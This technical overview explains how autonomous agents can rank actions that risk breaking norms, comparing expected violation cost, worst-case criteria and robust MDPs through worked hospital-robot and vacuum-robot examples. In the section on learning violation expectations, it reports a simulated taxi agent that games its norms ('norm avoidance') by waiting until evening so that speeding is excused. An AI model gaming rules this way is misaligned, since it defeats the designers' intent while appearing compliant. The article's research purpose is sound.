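# Risk criteria for autonomous agents that may violate norms

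## Norms, violation costs and uncertain outcomes

A norm is a requirement that an agent's behaviour ought to meet, such as "do not injure people" or "deliver on time". Autonomous agents, such as delivery robots, self-driving cars and software that acts for a user, often cannot know beforehand whether an action will break a norm, or how badly. For example, someone may step into a robot's corridor, its sensors may have missed a person already there, or it may be unclear whether the norm covers the case. The agent still has to choose an action, and waiting counts as one. It therefore needs a risk criterion, which is a rule for ranking actions by the whole range of violations that may follow from them. Roboticists, control engineers and moral philosophers have all worked on such rules, and they share a few concepts.

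### Scoring a violation

Scoring an agent against a norm as yes or no is crude and of little use, because it ignores how serious a violation is. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues specified the behaviour of self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, and their paper *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) explains the problem. If the speed limit is 45 km/h and a car scores 0 for staying below it and 1 otherwise, a second at 46 km/h counts the same as an hour at 120 km/h. A car that has to break the limit for a moment then has no reason to slow down again. The paper prefers to count the time above the limit, or to multiply that time by the largest excess. For collisions it proposes the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid a crash still has a reason to brake.

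A violation cost is a number, zero or more, that measures how badly a course of events breaks a norm or a set of norms. Zero means full compliance. Censi and colleagues do not classify any outcome as forbidden or infeasible, because sometimes every option is terrible and the agent must still pick the least terrible one.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a violation cost for norms that apply over time. They write each norm as a formula of linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "at every future step, the rooms are clean", and multiply its violations by a finite weight when adding up costs. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018), a short summary of this work, describes the measure of violation as the fewest time steps that one would have to remove from the record for the rest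 to satisfy the norm, with later steps counting slightly less than earlier ones.

The test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people who are speaking (5), don't damage itself (200), and don't let humans come to injury (40,000). In one scenario, the robot meets a puddle that would damage it but dries up in three steps. Waiting leaves the floor dirty for three steps, which at a discount factor of 0.99 gives a violation cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Vacuuming at once has a violation cost of 200, so the robot waits.

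### From a policy to a distribution of costs

An agent cannot predict people's behavior with certainty, so the same action can have different outcomes. The usual model for decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the transition probabilities, which are the chances of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. A policy assigns an action to each situation the agent may reach. The designer can choose the policy, but chance affects which events follow.

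*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and whose next delivery is two hours away. In each hour of waiting he dies with probability 0.6, so the policy of waiting both hours leaves him alive with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes his neighbour Carla's insulin without permission, both live with probability 0.6, Hal alone dies with probability 0.15, Carla alone dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as a cost of 10 and the theft is ignored, the policy of taking the insulin has three possible costs: 0 with probability 0.6, 10 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.1.

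*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) represents the violation of each rule under a policy as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on chance. Any single number for the policy therefore summarizes a distribution and leaves out information about it. In another vacuum robot scenario, for example, there is broken glass in one room, and a human walks in with probability 0.125 per time step. Kasenberg and Scheutz put the cost of ignoring the glass for one step at 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 or more. The 5,001 is an average of two possible costs for that step, 1 with probability 0.875 and 40,001 with probability 0.125.

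The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, the field in which agents learn policies from rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two actions can have equal expected returns (average total rewards) but very different risk profiles. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) mentions other properties of a policy that one might want to know, such as the variance of its return or the probability that the return falls below some level. An agent needs the full distribution of returns to calculate either.

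### A hospital robot with three options

For example, a hospital robot that must deliver medicine might have three norms: do not injure people, do not interrupt conversations, and deliver on time. If it goes through the ward, it injures a patient with probability 1 in 1,000, at a violation cost of 1,000. If it goes through the lounge, it interrupts a conversation with probability 1/2, at a cost of 4, and injures someone with probability 1 in 10 million, at a cost of 1,000. At most one of these two violations can happen on a single trip through the lounge. If the robot waits until the way is clear, the medicine is certain to arrive late, at a cost of 10.

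| Policy | No violation (cost 0) | Interruption (cost 4) | Late delivery (cost 10) | Injury (cost 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Lounge route | 0.4999999 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0000001 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The figures are invented. They are all on one scale that already includes the weights, with an injury counting as much as 100 late deliveries or 250 interruptions. The route through the ward is by far the most likely to involve no violation. An injury is 10,000 times less likely in the lounge, but half the trips there disturb somebody. Waiting injures nobody but always violates a norm.

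### Three sources of uncertainty

The probabilities in the table can stand for quite different kinds of ignorance, and the remedies for them differ as well.

One source of uncertainty is chance in the world. A patient may or may not step out of bed as the robot passes. The agent's own actions can change the probabilities. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a car that slows down near a crosswalk, which makes a pedestrian more likely to cross. The probabilities may also be unknown. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes the randomness that remains when the transition probabilities are known from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that their robot knows all the probabilities, but concede that this is rarely true. It is a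 strong assumption for a figure like 1 in 10 million, because no hospital will have data on tens of millions of trips through its lounge.

Another source of uncertainty is an incomplete view of the present state. Whether two people are talking in the lounge is already settled when the robot sets out, but the robot cannot see into the lounge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's best-known example, which involves this kind of uncertainty. Jill, a physician, can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve it without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although it is certain not to be the best drug. Choosing the action most likely to be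 best is therefore a bad rule, because it ignores how bad the outcome is when that action turns out not to be best.

The remaining uncertainty is about what the norm forbids. A robot could see everyone in the lounge and know every probability, yet still not know whether beeping as it passes counts as an interruption. *Metis AI* (2026) describes this with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term "open texture", which means that a legal concept has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of doubt. Norms also have exceptions, and according to *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to list them all in advance.

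Some of this doubt exists only because the written rules lack detail. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) audited some 37,000 moderation decisions on r/AskReddit, a Reddit forum, against three versions of the same rules: the headings alone, the headings with brief descriptions, and the full text with exceptions and worked examples. The share of ambiguous decisions was 10.8 percentage points lower with the full text than with the headings alone. This result comes from one forum, whose moderators had written a long rulebook. Other doubt remains however much detail is given. The book *Moral Uncertainty* opens with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that protect eight children from malaria. She may know every relevant fact about what the money would do and still not know whether she is obliged to give it away.

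In practice, the sources of uncertainty overlap. In the simulations of *Normative active inference* (2025), a driving agent must keep its lane unless an emergency permits it to cross over and yield the right of way. As long as it hears no siren, it keeps its lane with low confidence, because it is unsure of the situation and therefore of which norm applies. A better microphone would reduce this uncertainty, but no sensor would clarify the meaning of "interruption", which is a good reason to represent the two kinds of uncertainty separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) does so, with one probability distribution over the present state and another over whether an action in the estimated state is admissible. The agent then incurs a penalty that grows with one minus the probability of the likelier verdict, so a 99 to 1 split adds almost nothing and an even split adds the most.

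Chance and hidden states are easy to combine, because multiplying their probabilities gives a single distribution of costs. Uncertainty about norms is harder to include, because different interpretations of a norm may not measure badness on the same scale. Even maximising expected value can be done in several ways when an agent is unsure about both facts and norms, and *Decision under normative uncertainty* (2022) shows that these can lead to different decisions. The robot example avoids this difficulty because the meanings and costs of its norms are settled. The 1 in 1,000 in the ward comes from chance and the 1/2 in the lounge from a hidden state, and both appear in the table as ordinary probabilities.

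### Weights and lexical priority

Adding up violations of different norms requires a common scale, which weights provide. Kolker and colleagues observe that if an injury has a weight of 10 and a death has a weight of 100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which does not match intuition.

Lexical priority removes exchange rates between norms. The agent compares two options on the most important norm and considers the next norm only if they tie exactly, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that an infinitesimal gain on the top priority therefore beats a gain of any size on the one below. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of a task with such an order, and states that there is generally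 no straightforward way to write it as a single reward.

Putting a very large weight on injuries differs from giving lexical priority to avoiding them. Suppose the designer multiplies the cost of an injury by a very large number W and has the robot minimise the average cost. For any W, there is a probability of injury p so small that W × p × 1,000 is less than 10, the cost of a late delivery. At that probability or below, the robot goes, whereas under lexical priority it waits whenever p is above zero. Lexical priority therefore violates decision theory's continuity axiom, which requires valuations to change smoothly as probabilities change. Shakerinava and colleagues build on an older theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms, but not necessarily continuity, correspond to a list of numbers compared from the top down.

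When outcomes are certain, though, weights can reproduce strict priority exactly. The vacuum robot's discount factor caps the cost of leaving the floors dirty for ever at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while one step of injury to a human costs 40,000, so no amount of dirt can outweigh a certain injury. But the robot would accept a risk of injury below 100/40,000, or 1 in 400, to avoid permanently dirty floors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal with the same structure for absolute moral prohibitions, which puts an upper bound on the total value of all lesser considerations and sets the cost of breaking the prohibition above that bound. Under that proposal, a small enough risk of breaking the prohibition can still be worth taking.

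Designers can also combine a weighted sum with a lexical order. In the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, a rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or be incomparable to it. Wongpiromsarn gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an incomparable pair. A weighted sum corresponds to ranking all rules equally, and a lexical order corresponds to ranking them all from top to bottom.

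### Severity and attitude to risk

Two people can agree exactly on how bad an injury is and still disagree about the ward route, because they differ on how to combine a small chance of a bad outcome with a large chance of a good one. Attitude to risk therefore belongs in the rule that combines the chances, not in the violation cost, which expresses the severity of the outcome.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes a hypothetical government agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to leave a deposit to cover any costs the robot may cause. The deposit depends on the agency's attitude to risk, although the cost of each accident does not. A risk-neutral agency asks for the average cost, and a highly cautious one asks for the largest possible cost. A function that turns the distribution of a cost into one number in this way is called a risk measure.

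They also warn against "cost function hacking", the practice of making a robot cautious by tinkering with the costs. Suppose the hospital thinks its robot is too willing to enter the ward and raises the cost of an injury from 1,000 to 100,000. That may well keep the robot out, but an injury now counts as much as 10,000 late deliveries instead of 100, even when nothing is uncertain. A designer can coherently build caution into the numbers this way. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, allows it because an outcome twice as good need not have twice the utility. But the designer can then no longer read the numbers as measures of how bad the outcomes are.

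Four criteria have been the main candidates for combining the costs and probabilities of possible outcomes. Expected violation cost is the probability-weighted average cost. Worst-case violation is the highest possible cost, however unlikely. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, where the designer chooses the size of that share. A negligible-probability threshold excludes every violation less likely than a fixed level, and another criterion is then applied to the rest.

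## Minimising expected violation cost

The simplest way to rank policies is by the average cost of the violations they lead to. For each possible cost c, multiply c by the probability that the policy π leads to it, then add up the products:

E[C | π] = Σ P(C = c | π) × c

This sum is the expected violation cost, and the agent picks the policy that minimises it. For the hospital robot, it is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for the ward, 0.5 × 4 + 0.0000001 × 1,000 = 2.0001 for the lounge, and 10 for waiting. The robot therefore goes through the ward, despite the greater risk of injury there.

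The margin is thin, given how hard it is to measure a risk as small as the ward's. If the chance of an injury in the ward were 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000, the ward route would cost 2.5 and the robot would take the lounge. The robot would also take the lounge if the cost of an injury were raised to a little over 2,000.

### Suspending norms at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz introduced this objective for agents with conflicting norms in MDPs. Earlier planning methods looked for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying every norm for ever. When that probability is zero, all policies tie, so these methods cannot choose between them. The vacuum robot's norm, for example, is to keep the rooms clean at all times, but the human keeps making messes and the robot has to stop to recharge. A robot that cleans whenever it can and a robot that never moves therefore both have zero probability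 of full compliance.

The remedy is to let the robot suspend a norm for one time step, with a penalty for doing so. The planning software first translates each norm's temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the norm's status as events unfold. At every step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton advances as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton ignores that step and stays in its current state, and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step since the start. The robot may also revise past suspensions when later events show that a different choice would have led to a lower total penalty.

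The software then merges the states of the world and the states of all the automata into one larger MDP. A norm like "don't talk to people until they have finished speaking" depends on what happened earlier, and the merged state keeps track of that. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, give the equation that the lowest achievable expected cost V must satisfy. Slightly simplified, it is:

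V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [weights of the norms suspended on reaching s′ + 0.99 × V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and in each the robot suspends whichever norms make the bracket smallest. V appears on both sides, so the software solves the equation by value iteration. It starts with a guess of V for every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeats until the values converge. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the minimum.

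The method's computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms can be kept or suspended in 2⁴ = 16 combinations at each step, and twenty in more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that this growth makes the algorithm impractical on real systems.

### Broken glass and a phone call

The simplest simulation has only the cleaning norm, with a weight of 1. The robot vacuums for as long as its battery allows and then docks. It docks even though this leaves the rooms dirty for a few time steps, because a flat battery would leave them dirty for ever.

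The broken glass makes two more norms relevant. Ignoring the glass for a single step has a cost of at least 5,001, almost all of it from the risk to the human, whose injury has a weight of 40,000. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, because the damage this does to the robot has a cost of only 200.

The robot should leave the glass alone only if the probability p of an injury in that one step is below about 0.5%. The two options have the same expected cost when 1 + 40,000p = 200, which gives p = 199/40,000. The actual risk, 0.125, is about 25 times as high, so the decision does not depend on a precise estimate.

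The tolerable risk of 0.5% applies only if the glass would be gone after one step, but in the scenario it stays. A robot that waits one step and then vacuums incurs an expected 1 + 40,000p points now and 0.99 × 200 = 198 a step later. The total, 199 + 40,000p, is less than 200 only if p is below 1 in 40,000. The tolerable risk is about 200 times smaller because waiting now only postpones the damage. Discounting reduces the penalty for the damage by 2 points, but the dirty floor adds 1 back.

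In the last scenario, the robot can warn the human, who is on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on with probability 0.8. Interrupting has a weight of 5, so its expected cost is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the human can avoid the glass. The robot never picks it up, because a permanently dirty floor adds only 100 to the total, while vacuuming would add 200. The total of 103.96 is the lowest available, so with these weights the best policy leaves broken glass on the floor for good, which few people would want from a cleaning robot.

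### Learning how many violations to expect

Value iteration requires the probability of every transition, which a robot seldom has. Later researchers had agents learn by trial and error how many violations to expect. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) trained an agent that keeps two estimates for each action in each state: the expected future reward and the expected future penalties for violations. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formal rules, checks whether the norms forbid the action taken. If they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1, the second estimate is the expected discounted number of violations. One version of the agent considers only the actions with the lowest such estimate and takes the one with the highest expected reward.

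Neufeld tested this on a miniature Pac-Man game with a single ghost. Eating the ghost earns 200 points, but the norms forbid it. An agent trained on the score alone ate an average of 0.851 ghosts per game. An agent that also learned about violations ate 0.142 and won more often (82% of games against 68.5%). Also blocking this second agent's forbidden actions during play reduced its average to 0.001. With the same block, the agent trained on the score alone ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games. Neufeld compares that agent to a car that is stopped only at the gate of a private road and has to turn back, whereas a car that predicts the violation takes another route from the start.

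This is good evidence that learned expectations are useful for planning ahead, though it comes from a very small game. Schiehl (2023) extended the approach to neural networks in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The agents complied and won most of their games in a simplified Pac-Man, but did worse in a more complex version.

A plain count treats all violations alike. The hospital robot can expect 0.001 violations in the ward, 0.5000001 in the lounge and 1 if it waits, so an agent that minimises the expected count also takes the ward route. If the chance of injuring a patient in the ward were 40%, the expected violation cost of that route would be 400, but the agent would still take it because 0.4 is less than 0.5.

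*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) suggests counting each violation by its norm's weight instead of as 1, so many light violations can outweigh a single grave one. It also relaxes the filter by adding a tolerance. Suppose three actions have expected violation counts of 0, 0.2 and 1 and expected rewards of 10, 15 and 20. A strict filter leaves only the first. With a tolerance of 0.3, the second also passes, and the agent chooses it because its expected reward is higher. In a simulated taxi task, a tolerance of 1 led the agent to cut across a pavement, gaining more reward but committing one violation.

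Another taxi learned to comply in a way its designer had not intended. Its norms excused speeding when it was running late, and it counted as late whenever it carried a passenger in the evening. When there was no penalty for waiting, the taxi waited until evening and then drove fast. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The value of a low expected number of violations therefore depends on how well violations are defined.

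Another way to train agents to comply is the restraining bolt, a set of temporal-logic formulas that each carry a reward or punishment. It is named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each norm as a separate objective and punished violations instead of rewarding compliance. (An agent rewarded for compliance may drag out its task to collect more rewards.) They proved that a policy optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each.

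No such policy exists when the norms conflict. The designer then ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest weights that make a weighted sum reproduce the ranking. In the test, a simulated merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset and its second is to stay out of dangerous areas. The computed weights are 15.5 for the market and 57.5 for the danger. The less important norm has the larger weight, probably because the merchant earns its reward at the market and would go there anyway, while the route through a second dangerous area offers more to collect. The weights therefore produce the desired behaviour on one map but don't measure how bad each violation is. Calculating them took about two and a half hours for a small grid.

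### The case for averaging

Much of the appeal of expected cost is that it is additive. The expected cost of a day's work is the sum of the expected costs of its parts, even if one violation makes another more likely. A designer can therefore assess norms, time steps and trips separately and then total the results. Most other summaries of a distribution lack this property. For example, the worst-case costs of the parts do not usually add up to the worst-case cost of the whole day.

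Additivity also allows a long decision problem to be solved backwards from its end, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each of two hours without insulin, and a death has a cost of 10. The second hour, if he reaches it, has an expected cost of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The first hour also has an expected cost of 6, and Hal survives it with probability 0.4, so waiting has a total expected cost of 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4. Evaluating the first hour required only one number from the second, its expected cost. Taking Carla's insulin has an expected cost of 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 5 (still ignoring the theft). The best continuation from any state does not depend on the costs already incurred, so a plan made this way will not look wrong halfway through.

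Another argument is that an agent that minimises expected cost will almost certainly have the lowest total cost in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average cost of many independent trips approaches the expected cost. Over 100,000 deliveries, the ward route would injure about 100 patients, at a total cost of around 100,000. The lounge route would cause about 50,000 interruptions and probably no injuries, at a total cost of around 200,000.

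However, the average cost can take many trips to settle near its expected value. After 100 trips through the ward, there is a 90% chance that nobody has been hurt and the average cost is still zero. The standard deviation of the average falls to a tenth of the expected value only after about 100,000 trips. The long-run argument is therefore sound for a fleet of delivery robots, but it gives little reason to minimise expected cost in a choice that an agent makes once.

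Expected-utility theory offers a justification that does not depend on repetition. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The preferences must rank every pair of gambles, contain no cycles and satisfy continuity, which lexical priority violates. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that an agent that prefers the ward route to the lounge route still prefers it when a coin toss may cancel the delivery.

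The theorem guarantees that a suitable utility function exists, but not that utility falls in proportion to violation cost. A hospital could satisfy all four axioms while minimising the expected square of the cost. The ward would then score 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, the lounge 8.1 and waiting 100, so the robot would go through the lounge. The axioms therefore support minimising expected violation cost only if costs are scaled so that a violation with twice the cost is worth taking exactly twice the risk to avoid.

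### Spread of outcomes

The most common complaint is that the average does not show how the costs are spread. The ward route has the same expected cost as a policy that always costs 1, such as one that slightly delays every trip. The criterion ranks the two equally, although the ward route sometimes injures a patient.

The spread evens out over many trips, as defenders can reply, but only if the trips are independent. Suppose 10,000 robots each make one trip through a ward. If each has a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a patient, about ten patients are hurt, and hardly ever more than 25. Suppose instead that the risk comes from a software flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present in all the robots at once, and that a robot with the flaw always injures someone. Then either nobody is hurt or 10,000 people are. In both cases the expected number of injuries is ten and the expected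 cost is 10,000. A health authority would have good reason to treat these situations differently, and robots that run the same software are much more like the second.

A better reply is that if 10,000 simultaneous injuries are worse than 10,000 separate ones, the violation cost should reflect this, for instance by rising faster than the number of injuries. The example with squared costs shows that this is coherent. But the designer can then no longer add up the costs of separate steps, because squaring a total gives a different result from adding the squares. The planner has to track the cost incurred so far as part of the state, which makes the criterion less simple, and simplicity was one reason to use it. Such a cost also mixes attitude to risk with severity, which Majumdar and Pavone warn against.

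### Dependence on the weights

Over 100,000 deliveries, accepting about 100 injuries to avoid 50,000 interruptions may well seem absurd. Chance plays almost no part at that scale, because both totals are nearly certain. The objection is to treating one injury as equivalent to 250 interruptions, and it would apply to any criterion that used the same combined costs.

How much the weights matter depends on the situation. In the follow-up paper, Kasenberg and Scheutz placed an agent in the bottom-left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. One norm is to stay in the top-left cell as much as possible, and another is to avoid the cell in between. Each move has a one in five chance of going astray, so passing near the forbidden cell is risky too. If the avoidance norm has less than about 1.82 times the weight of the other norm, the agent goes straight through the forbidden cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5 times, it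 goes round through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 it keeps to the far side of the grid. Above 14, it no longer tries to reach the top-left cell. The designer therefore needs to get the ratio of the weights into the right range, but its exact value within that range makes no difference.

An agent can also infer weights from the behaviour of others. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their algorithm ten short demonstrations from each of the four ranges. It did not recover the exact weights (it estimated 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.67 and 0.33), but in three ranges it reproduced the demonstrated behaviour perfectly. In the fourth it found the right range but chose wrong actions in some cells. The demonstrations came from their own planner, which minimises expected violation cost, and people may not minimise it. Weights that explain behaviour in one setting can also be wrong in another, where the boundaries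 between the ranges differ.

Weights also do not define a unit of violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz count time steps, but they acknowledge that the badness of breaking a real moral norm probably does not depend mainly on how long the violation lasts. Counting steps also makes the violation cost depend on the length of a step. If a programmer halves that length, a dirty floor lasts for twice as many steps and its violation cost about doubles, while the violation cost of an injury that takes up a single step stays the same.

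### Violations in the distant future

With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 69 steps away counts half as much as one now. An injury to a human that is certain to happen 528 steps from now has a discounted cost of about 198, so the vacuum robot would not damage itself now, at a cost of 200, to prevent it. If a step lasts one second, the injury is less than nine minutes away, and hardly anyone thinks that such a delay makes an injury matter less.

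Kasenberg and Scheutz discount future costs because otherwise every policy that keeps breaking a norm forever would have an infinite cost, and the robot could not compare such policies. They call discounting debatable and consider two alternatives. One is to plan for a fixed number of steps, which is similarly short-sighted because it ignores everything after the last step. The other is to minimise the average cost per step over an infinite future, but then a single injury adds nothing because its cost is spread over infinitely many steps.

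In some tasks, the discount accounts for the chance that the task ends before a violation can occur. If the task has a 1% chance of ending at every step, multiplying a future violation's cost by 0.99 per step gives the exact expected cost. This justifies the discount only when the task really ends at that rate, and only for harms that its ending would prevent. It doesn't justify discounting injuries from broken glass, for example, because these can still happen after the robot's battery has died.

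The objection has a simpler answer for tasks that are sure to end. Alcaraz recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations in these tasks, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight even if the agent still discounts its rewards. The hospital robot's delivery ends within minutes, and the expected costs of 1, 2.0001 and 10 are undiscounted.

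## Guarding against the worst case

An agent that minimises expected violation cost accepts a grave risk if it is rare enough. A more cautious agent can ignore how rare the risk is and look only at the highest cost that a policy π could lead to:

W(π) = max { c : P(C = c | π) > 0 }

A policy's worst-case violation is the largest violation it could cause, and the agent picks the policy that minimises it. For the hospital robot, the worst case is 1,000 in the ward, 1,000 in the lounge and 10 for waiting, so the robot waits. The criterion ignores how likely a violation is, as long as its probability is above zero. It therefore ranks the ward and the lounge equally, although an injury is 10,000 times less likely in the lounge.

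Avoiding the worst outcome can also make serious harm more likely. If Hal, the diabetic without insulin, waits two hours for his delivery, the worst outcome is his own death, at a cost of 10. If he takes Carla's insulin, the worst outcome is that both die, at a cost of 20. Under this criterion he should wait, but he would then die with probability 0.84. If he took Carla's insulin, each of them would die with probability 0.25.

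### Which outcomes the model lists

The worst-case criterion ignores how likely each outcome is, so the decision depends on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose someone points out that a patient could die because the medicine is late, with a probability of 1 in 10 billion and a violation of 2,000. This adds only 0.0000002 to the expected violation of waiting, but it raises the worst-case violation from 10 to 2,000. The robot now sets off, with no preference between the ward and the lounge.

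Omitting an outcome can matter just as much. If a programmer rounds the lounge's 1 in 10 million chance down to zero, the worst case there falls from 1,000 to 4 and the robot chooses the lounge. The same rounding changes the expected cost by 0.0001.

A more complete model makes the problem worse. Almost anything a robot does, including standing still in a corridor, could injure someone through some odd chain of events. Once the model includes all of these, every option has about the same worst case, and the criterion either gives no basis for choosing or leads to the frozen robots described in a later section. In practice, designers have to exclude some outcomes as too unlikely, which is a judgement about probabilities.

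### The worst case over models

An agent can also guard against wrong probabilities, which are a different concern from bad luck. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of these are often far from accurate. The hospital robot's narrow preference for the ward is an example of this sensitivity.

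In a robust MDP, the designer replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables, the uncertainty set, which contains every table that is still plausible given the data. The agent works out a policy's expected violation cost under each table P in the set 𝒫 and keeps the highest. It then chooses the policy for which this number is lowest:

min over π of max over P in 𝒫 of E[C | π, P]

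*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, often called "Nature", picks the table that is worst for it. A designer can build the set by drawing an interval around each observed frequency, with narrower intervals where there are more observations. If a set built this way has a 95% chance of containing the true table, the true expected cost of the chosen policy has at least a 95% chance of staying within the computed maximum.

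The agent can find its policy by working backwards, as in an ordinary MDP. In 2005, Iyengar modelled the uncertainty by giving each pair of a state and an action its own set of probability distributions, and proved that the main results of dynamic programming then carry over. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) credits Iyengar and Nilim and El Ghaoui with the resulting robust Bellman equation. For violation costs it is:

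V(s) = min over actions a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [cost of reaching s′ + γ × V(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions over the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The only change from the ordinary equation is the inner maximum. Value iteration still converges to a unique solution. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) report in an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that a suitable choice of sets adds practically no computation.

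Suppose the ward has two bays and the robot has to cross both. Its best estimate of the injury risk is 1 in 2,000 per bay, or about 1 in 1,000 in total, but the data are consistent with anything from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 500 per bay. An injury ends the trip, and there is no discounting. The calculation starts with the second bay, where the least favourable expected cost is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2. Turning back there would make the delivery late and cost 10, so the robot would go on. From the first bay, the least favourable expected cost of crossing both is 0.002 × 1,000 + 0.998 × 2 = 3.996. In the lounge, suppose the probability of an interruption is between 0.4 and 0.6 and that of an injury is at most 1 in a million. The least favourable expected cost is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 2.401.

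| Policy | Expected cost, best estimate | Highest expected cost over the set of models | Worst-case violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward route | 1 | 3.996 | 1,000 |
| Lounge route | 2.0001 | 2.401 | 1,000 |
| Waiting | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The robot takes the ward under the first criterion, the lounge under the second and neither under the third. The worst case over models is milder than the worst case over outcomes because each model still averages over good and bad outcomes. Nature can raise the risk of an injury only as far as the data allow. If the set contains a single table, the criterion is the same as expected violation cost. If it contains every possible distribution over the listed outcomes, Nature can make the worst one certain, and the criterion is the same as worst-case violation. The size of the set therefore determines how cautious the criterion is. Adding a remote outcome has little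 effect if its probability has a low upper limit. A late death with a probability of at most 1 in 10 billion would add only 0.0000002 to the cost of waiting.

### What the set leaves out

The robust Bellman equation lets Nature choose separately for every state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. This can make the agent too pessimistic. Suppose the ward has one nurse, who is always in one of the two bays, and the risk in her bay is only 1 in 4,000. The two bays then can't both have a risk of 1 in 500, and the highest expected cost of the ward route is about 2.25. That is less than the lounge's 2.401, so the robot should take the ward. But the equation leaves out the link between the bays and gives 3.996 for the ward, so the robot takes the lounge.

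Grand-Clément gives an example in which ignoring such links makes learning useless. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Under one table, the first action always leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and the other table reverses this. An agent without memory can do no better than toss a coin every time. An agent with memory can toss a coin once, see which state it reaches and choose correctly from then on. But if Nature may choose a table separately for each action, both actions can lead to the bad state, so memory doesn't help.

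Designers accept this because, without any such assumption, even finding the worst expected return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Grand-Clément also describes intermediate assumptions, such as letting Nature choose separately for each state but not for each action.

The criterion also penalises a lack of data. Suppose the hospital's only evidence about the lounge is 1,000 trips without an injury. At 95% confidence, that rules out only risks above about 3 in 1,000. The lounge's least favourable expected cost is then 2.4 + 3 = 5.4, so the robot chooses the ward, where people have been hurt, over the lounge, where nobody has, because the ward has better records. This is defensible if the hospital really knows nothing more about the lounge, but it would do better to collect more data or use what it knows about why people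 get hurt.

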